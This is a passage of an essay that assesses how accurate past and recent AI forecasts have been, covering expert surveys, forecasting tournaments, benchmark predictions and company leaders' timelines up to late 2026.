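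Kurzweil's shorter-range record is mixed. Armstrong and colleagues split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. In 531 assessments, the volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues call this impressive, since many of the statements were quite specific. Kurzweil scored himself far higher, at 102 out of 108 in one assessment and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues trust Kurzweil's trend lines more than his judgment, because someone who marks their own failures as successes will not learn much from them.

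Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might be ten. The five-year deadline fell in 2021 and the ten-year one only in late 2026. AI has become useful for reading some kinds of scan. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support reduced the work of reading breast X-rays by 44%, and the radiologists found more cancers. But American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

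That is fair, but his advice was about the whole job, and radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Even a correct forecast about images would not have meant that hospitals needed fewer radiologists, because cheaper scans can lead doctors to order more.

### Predictions that machines would fail

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He thought decent chess programs were a long way off and mentioned that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's program. Critics later turned this into a claim that no computer would ever play even good amateur chess. In 1967 the program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus, to the delight of many AI researchers. But Dreyfus was an amateur, and a computer didn't beat the world champion for another thirty years.

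Dreyfus was right about the next few decades of AI as a whole. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, as it did, and he identified ambiguous language, context and the unconscious side of perception as the main difficulties. Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus went wrong when he generalized from the methods of the time to what was possible. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", and that in the long run researchers would have to think of "non-digital automata". Today's language models run on digital computers, but they learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so he was right that researchers needed a different approach.

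Go players made a similar mistake about their own game. Two months after Deep Blue's victory, the *New York Times* quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut as saying "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and he thought it might take even longer. Go has far too many possible moves for a program to search as Deep Blue searched chess, and a person could then beat the best programs after a few months' practice. Like Rutherford, Hut treated good evidence about one method as evidence about all methods. DeepMind's AlphaGo studied human games and played itself to learn which positions were promising, rather than searching as Deep Blue did. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

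The two predictions were off by similar factors. Simon and Newell allowed ten years for chess and it took 40, a factor of four. Hut allowed a hundred years for Go and it took 19, a factor of about five.

| Prediction | Made | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer does well at the five-minute imitation game | 1950 | About 2000 | 2014 or 2025 |
| Computer is world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Beat the champion in 1997 |
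| Machines can do any work a man can do | 1960 | 1980 | Not yet |
| Few parts of intellect beyond machines | 1967 | About 1997 | Much closer by 2026, still disputed |
| Means to create superhuman intelligence | 1993 | 2023, or 2030 at the latest | Open |
| Computer beats people at Go | 1997 | 2097 or later | 2016 |
| Computer passes a strict Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | Open |
| Deep learning outdoes radiologists | 2016 | 2021, perhaps 2026 | On some scans, not in the whole job |

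### Ninety-five dates

People remember these predictions because they were bold or because they failed, so the predictions are weak evidence of how well forecasters do in general. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to be more systematic. They used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had built by searching for predictions published since 1950. It contained 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI.

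To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. For a group of experts, he used the median member's prediction. If a prediction gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. Some wordings required judgment, such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range with a midpoint 15 years away or a final date 30 years away.

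The predicted dates varied widely, in some cases by fifty years. Some clustered, however, between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. This range included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). One popular explanation is that researchers choose a date about twenty years away because it is soon enough to make their work seem important but too distant for anyone to hold them to it. Armstrong and Sotala consider the clustering only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

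It also has a more innocent explanation. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that a reasonable forecast can look the same years later. Someone who thinks AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving in any year will always give a median date about twenty years away, whether asked in 1980 or 2010, without being evasive. But they do have to explain why decades of failure have not lowered the 3.4%.

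Another theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes–Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. About 17% would fall in that window by chance if the gaps between the predicted date and death were spread evenly over sixty years. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which uses a corrected version of the data, reports almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how far away they predicted AI to be. The theory seems wrong, at least for forecasters in general.

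Armstrong and Sotala also compared all the predictions with the 15 that had already failed. Both groups clustered around the same numbers of years ahead, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that current forecasters were repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts found a flaw in this reasoning. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, ten people predict AI in ten years, ten in twenty years and ten in thirty. By 2011, 60 of the 90 predictions have failed, and half of those are ten-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions were. Short predictions fail sooner, so they are overrepresented among the failures. If the failed predictions look like the full set, the later forecasters must have been giving a different mix of dates from the earlier ones.

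AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and predictions that were not about general AI, which left 65 predictions. Among these, predictions made before and after 2000 were similar in how far ahead they put AI. But all six predictions made before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

### An error about the experts

The best-known finding of the 2012 paper, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at their predicted date, in which one option was "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave an argument instead of relying on intuition therefore counted as a non-expert,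 while a journalist who relied on what experts said could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both groups.

Armstrong redid the comparison with people sorted by field. Among predictions by AGI researchers, 54% put AGI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The groups seem to differ, though some contain only a handful of people. In AI Impacts' version of the data, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know more about the problem, but people are also more likely to choose that work if they already think AGI is near, so the difference doesn't show which group is right.

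Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but disagreed that it overturns the paper's conclusion. Experts still disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and research on expertise suggests that forecasters who get so little feedback will predict poorly. These are good reasons to doubt any one expert's date, but they do not show that experts know no more than other people, as the mistaken comparison had seemed to. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the mistaken finding in their 2014 paper.

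### The researchers nobody quotes

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie 1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Donald Michie, who ran an AI department at Edinburgh, wrote that an objective basis for forecasting was "lacking at present" and that he could only record opinions. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of the respondents expected computers to show intelligence at an adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

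Most respondents to Michie's 1972 survey were far less optimistic than the famous quotations about AI suggest. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts their median prediction at fifty years, or 2022, which was further away than the medians of almost all later surveys. The figure is rough, because respondents seem to have had only five options, and somebody who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie said very little about how the poll was conducted. By most definitions, human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, so only the 42% of respondents who expected it to take longer were right.

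The poll cannot show what researchers believed in 1960, because by 1972 they had seen machine translation fail and, in the United States, lose its government funding. Muehlhauser's history suggests that at least some of the founders did expect human-level AI within a couple of decades, and that enthusiasm peaked between 1956 and 1973. Most researchers then became cautious. Even the boom of the early 1980s was mainly in "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn each other against promising too much.

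Some researchers were sceptical from the start. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704, a computer millions of times slower than a modern phone, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, the director of research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but he told the same panel that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components work together and no single one has a simple function. In 1963 he wrote that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

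Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of reading and conversation, but would probably have come closer to Shannon's view after more than 40. He acknowledges that he has the benefit of hindsight, but his guess suggests that a careful outsider in the 1960s could have found good reasons to doubt the predictions before they failed.

The difference between the poll and the quotations is partly a selection effect. Most early papers on AI gave no date, and people who expected results soon had more reason to publish one. Suppose 27 of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within 20 years, as in Michie's poll. If each of those 27 has a 20% chance of publishing a date and each of the others has a 4% chance, about five optimists and three others will publish one. Someone who reads only the published dates will think nearly two-thirds of the field expects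 AI within 20 years. AI Impacts estimates that public statements give dates about ten years earlier than surveys of similar people, although the comparison is rough and about half of the surveys showed no clear difference.

The way researchers collect predictions can add to the bias. Armstrong reduced each group of experts to its median, so the opinions of dozens of computer scientists counted the same in the 2012 data as one person's remark. Grace counts only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in that dataset, while 63 people answered Michie's question. Muehlhauser notes that about 70% of the 65 predictions in the cleaned version come from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and a series of interviews in 2011–2012. Many of these people had read each other's work and argued with each other, so their agreement is weaker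 evidence than the same number of independent predictions would be.

People also quote sceptics' failed predictions but hardly ever their correct ones. Hut's prediction of a hundred years is still quoted because AlphaGo won so soon afterwards. Shannon's "long way in the future" was a better forecast than Good's 1978 or Simon's twenty years, but it had no date, so nobody could enter it in a database of timelines.

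## Expert surveys and scored forecasts of AI milestones

A survey avoids part of this bias because its organizers decide whom to ask and count every answer, including those from researchers who would never have published a date. AI Impacts and others have surveyed thousands of AI researchers since 2016. Since 2021, forecasters have also made many predictions about AI with exact deadlines, and enough of those deadlines have passed to show which mistakes forecasters tend to make.

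### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted (21%) replied. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061.

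AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with almost identical questions. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059, which a later analysis changed to 2060. In October 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that this round gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

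| Round | Researchers who answered | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed in the six years to 2022, but became 13 years earlier in little more than a year after that. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. GPT-4 was much better than earlier models, and a surprise that large can justify a large revision. But ChatGPT was a more polished version of models that researchers could already use in the summer of 2022, so some of the revision probably came from respondents paying more attention to existing evidence.

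Some of the difference in dates may also come from who answered. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) and got a 50% date of 2060. The people they contacted for the first time held much the same beliefs as the others. This suggests that new respondents alone do not move the date much, although the survey also changed the definition to "every or almost every task".

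Most of the people AI Impacts invites to its surveys do not reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to take part. AI Impacts looked for such a bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias between those groups less likely, but the views of non-respondents on AGI are still unknown.

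The next round took place in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked some respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable. An occupation counts once machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them. In 2023, 774 people answered, and their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for HLMI.

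These forecasts contradict the definitions. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation, and full automation should become feasible no later than HLMI. The two forecast dates also moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but researchers with settled views would not have given such different answers.

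The earlier questions may explain part of the gap. People in the full-automation group had just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of an occupation that machines would take over last. Picturing these hard cases may have led them to later dates, and the HLMI group may have given dates that were too early because they forgot about such cases. But picturing a surgeon may also have made people think about patients' trust and hospital rules, which AI Impacts had told them to ignore, and so give dates that were too late. The surveys cannot show which group was closer to the truth.

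The published dates also depend on how the answers are combined. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that an analyst has to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 30% and 30%. The average is 50%, so the published date would be 2047, although two of the three think HLMI unlikely by then. Using the median instead would give a later date. The date for full automation depends even more on the fitted curve, because the respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years only considered the next few decades.

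Survey results also depend on which conference the respondents attend. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). The median respondent expected a 50% chance that AI could do 99% of paid human tasks by 2068. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, and were more confident in them, than people at the two general conferences.

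### Milestones that have come due

The 2016 respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, several of which somebody can now check.

| Milestone | 50% date given in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Robots were still far slower in 2022 |
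| Write simple, readable Python programs | About 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do it in 2021 |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | About 2024 | No general-purpose robot could do it by then |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | About 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | In December 2025 a program solved all 12 problems, some of them after the time limit |
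| Routinely prove theorems fit for leading journals | About 2059 | Arguably reached in 2026 |

The enormous apparent errors in the last two rows come from a biased sample, because a milestone dated 2050 can have been settled by 2026 only if it arrived early. The milestones due by now are a fairer test. Most of those that needed only a computer came early, and the two that needed robot hands came late.

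Later surveys show the same problem with mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's model solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Many respondents may have given a small chance to a date that early, but bad luck is unlikely to explain a median forecast that was off by about 28 years.

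By contrast, in 2023 researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to fine-tune a language model by 2028. By the end of 2025, an AI system had scored slightly above a human expert baseline on a set of similar research problems. The forecast was still too late, but by two or three years instead of nearly thirty.

Forecast dates for creative work have changed a great deal between surveys. The 2019 respondents expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. *Forecasting AI Progress* compares this with 2059 in the 2016 survey, but the 2016 paper itself gives 2049. With either figure, the expected date became at least 15 years earlier in the three years between surveys.

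### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict how well the best AI models would do on four benchmarks. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics.

When the forecasts were made, the best model solved about 7% of the MATH problems. The forecasters' median prediction was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025, and Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high. A Google model reached 50.3% in June 2022, about three years ahead of the forecast. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57% and the result was 68%. The forecasters had considered both results very unlikely.

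The other two benchmarks tested how well programs recognise images and videos. The forecasters slightly overestimated progress on one (70.4% against an actual 66.6%) and underestimated it on the other (73% against 75.3%). Their large errors were about language models, which were improving fastest.

A low score can make rapid progress look slow. Todd points out that, when progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to compare the odds of a correct answer, p / (1 − p). At 7% the odds are about 1 to 13. The forecast of 12.7% implied that the odds would roughly double by the following June, but they rose 13-fold. The forecast was therefore much too low even when measured in odds, though the shape of the curve does explain why so many people underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise.

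Steinhardt then registered his own predictions for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he concluded that AI experts had done fairly well that year, though the year before he had thought they were even further off than professional forecasters. Two predictions are too few to prove skill, but they suggest that people who study a benchmark closely can learn from a bad forecast.

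### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were a mix of experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. They tried to persuade each other, then gave probabilities on 172 questions.

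By 2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had given to what happened on four measures of AI progress. The measures include QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
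|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the IMO by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters gave every outcome a lower probability than the experts did. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, so the experts' figures made the full set of results about 65 times as likely. That would be overwhelming evidence for the experts if the four outcomes were independent, but the same improvement in language models lies behind all of them, so the misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

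### Gold at the Olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to improve in sudden leaps, while Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, expects smoother progress. In November 2021 they looked for a question on which their views would lead to different predictions. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave "at least 16%". In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

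Yudkowsky gave this result twice the probability that Christiano did, which is only weak evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Both thought the event unlikely, but both did better than the superforecasters, who still gave it only 2.3% the following year.

Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He specified in advance that the hardest problem would normally be problem 6, but would be problem 3 if, for instance, problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024 a DeepMind system solved problem 6, which very few students managed. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the system did not solve it. In 2025 the gold-medal system solved every problem except the sixth. The event therefore did not happen, although anyone judging difficulty by students' results in 2024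 might say it had.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast AI progress over the next year, and 421 people did. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, 17 years earlier than the date from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

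| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer's programs | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
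| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did much better than those in 2021. They were almost exactly right about two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some who guessed too low on Cybench thought companies would hesitate to publish scores that made their models look dangerous. They were wrong about how companies would behave, which no trend in AI ability would have shown.

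Respondents forecast revenue and public concern less accurately than benchmark results. Their revenue forecast was just over half the actual figure, partly because it started from an outdated number. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that, which was at the upper end of the growth many respondents assumed, would have given about $19 billion, still far too low. They also expected public concern to grow about fivefold, but it grew by half.

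### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new predictions every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that nearly all the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than the warnings of AI company leaders.

In late summer 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. The median forecast in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI solved or substantially helped to solve one within about a year, and another when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Todd, a panel member who writes about AI forecasting, had given a 7% chance of this happening before the end of 2027 and calls that forecast "woefully off".

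In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median predictions of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

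The panel apparently assumed that progress would return to its older pace, so its forecast was too low. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's older estimate. The 131-day doubling time that METR had reported in January would have given nearly six hours. Todd admits he made similar mistakes in early 2025 by choosing numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one.

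Even the more optimistic panellists, such as Todd, greatly underestimated AI progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above most of the panel's forecasts, but AI had already passed 50% by the end of 2025.

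Qualitative predictions can be hard to score, even for the person who made them. Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, made ten qualitative predictions in January 2026 and reviewed them about five months before the year ended. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she says she initially thought her prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal had clearly failed. When she checked, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

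LEAP has also had trouble with wording. It asked panellists to predict how many of their colleagues would later judge AI progress to have been "rapid", but at first misreported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. If every panellist were sure that 20% of the others would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be close to zero, not 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after a critic pointed this out, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records.

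### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and his co-authors in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It includes many numbers that readers can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario, estimate that AI moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures in 2025. At that rate, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality. By July 2026, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%.

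The result depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging within categories first gives between 58% and 66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors chose the method that gives the lower result, which counts in their favour because they were marking their own work.

Revenue, by contrast, exceeded the scenario's forecast. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at about $65 billion. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. However, it described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later, so someone who read it as a median forecast would have expected somewhat more progress than they did.

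The scenario's most important claim is that AI will speed up AI research, and evidence on this has only just begun to arrive. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported that the scenario's authors had hardly changed their dates and felt "somewhat more confident". In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario, and called this "very unexpected". Progress was therefore ahead of the scenario on the measure that matters most to its ending, although it was behind on most others. But if the total speed-up was 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, there would be no lead.

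### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On 6 September 2026 the company said it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

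OpenAI judged this by its own measurements. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and coding agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for each day a person worked. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that they had more computing power as well. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that the 3.1 figure measures work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

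Success rates come closer to testing the goal. An AI program reviewed tasks that researchers had given to agents, estimated how long each would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. Those tasks are also shorter than the "few days" in the definition.

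OpenAI's claim is believable by its own definition, because an intern works under direction and needs help. But it isn't a forecast that came true in the same way as gold at the Olympiad. Outside examiners set and marked the Olympiad, whereas OpenAI chose the goal, worked towards it, wrote the definition and judged the result, without publishing a pass mark beforehand. A stricter examiner might have set questions from unpublished papers, as in the study where AI agents failed on both.

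OpenAI has something to gain from announcing success, but the announcement was not simply an advertisement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, the same weekend, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described growing dangers and said he hoped the industry would slow down.

### Too slow and too fast

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI models would improve at tasks done on a computer, and their largest errors have been in mathematics. Their recent errors on other benchmarks are smaller. Over a year, AI Digest readers' forecasts were off by at most twenty points, some too high and others too low, and *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast by about a third.

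Forecasters' errors about AI's effects on the world are less consistent. Todd reports that most of the LEAP panel expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined yearly rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Forecasters again underestimated the pace of change on these measures, but so far they have been right that AI would have little visible effect on national output and employment.

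Forecasts that proved too early usually predicted that AI would take over whole jobs. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most widely repeated predictions. It lists five as settled by September 2026 and only one of those, gold at the Olympiad, as correct. The four failures include Hinton's remark about radiologists, Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by that year. Todd judges company leaders less harshly, arguing that someone who took what they promised within six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done well. Both judgments can be correct, since the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss.

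Five prominent predictions are too few to generalize from, but they match the 2016 survey, in which laundry-folding robots took longer than forecast. The pattern also appears outside AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Building physical plants takes money, permits and years of work, and even people who know this seem to allow too little time for it. A forecast date for AGI that includes robots, or that depends on how fast employers change, combines this error with the opposite error of underestimating software progress, and the two may partly cancel.

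### Experts and generalists

Over all 38 settled questions in the 2022 tournament, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. As individuals, though, neither group did better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still did not beat extending the trend.

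AI was the exception, where experts clearly did better than superforecasters. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust cautiously, which works very well for coups and elections but poorly for a technology that is speeding up. They have since revised their views more than the experts have. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their rating of how important AI will be by 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while experts raised theirs by 0.20. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. By the trend line Naam used, models had passed that point by September 2026.

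Famous forecasters have no special advantage either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, Nate Silver, known for predicting elections, said in 2025 that AI would need 10–15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled people on its own test. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, including first. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, but the leaderboard is public. Cowen seems to have been right, at least for questions that resolve within months.

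These scores are not yet enough to tell whose long-range dates to believe. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100. Among the 421 forecasters for 2025, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. One explanation, suggested by Epoch AI, is that forecasters such as Lifland and Erdil can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI because they interpret high scores differently. A tournament question on whether Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists will test long-range forecasts more directly. In 2022, the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

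## How much confidence current timelines can bear

The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all predict AGI, or something close to it, within about three years. The LEAP panel's date is 2050. Only some of these predictions come with a probability, and they refer to several different kinds of machine.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October that AGI was two to three years away. In June he had said three to five years, give or take one, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. The four months between the two forecasts account for part of the change. Three to five years from June is mid-2029 to mid-2031, and two to three years from October is late 2028 to late 2029. The early end of his range is therefore about eight months sooner, and the late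 end about twenty months sooner.

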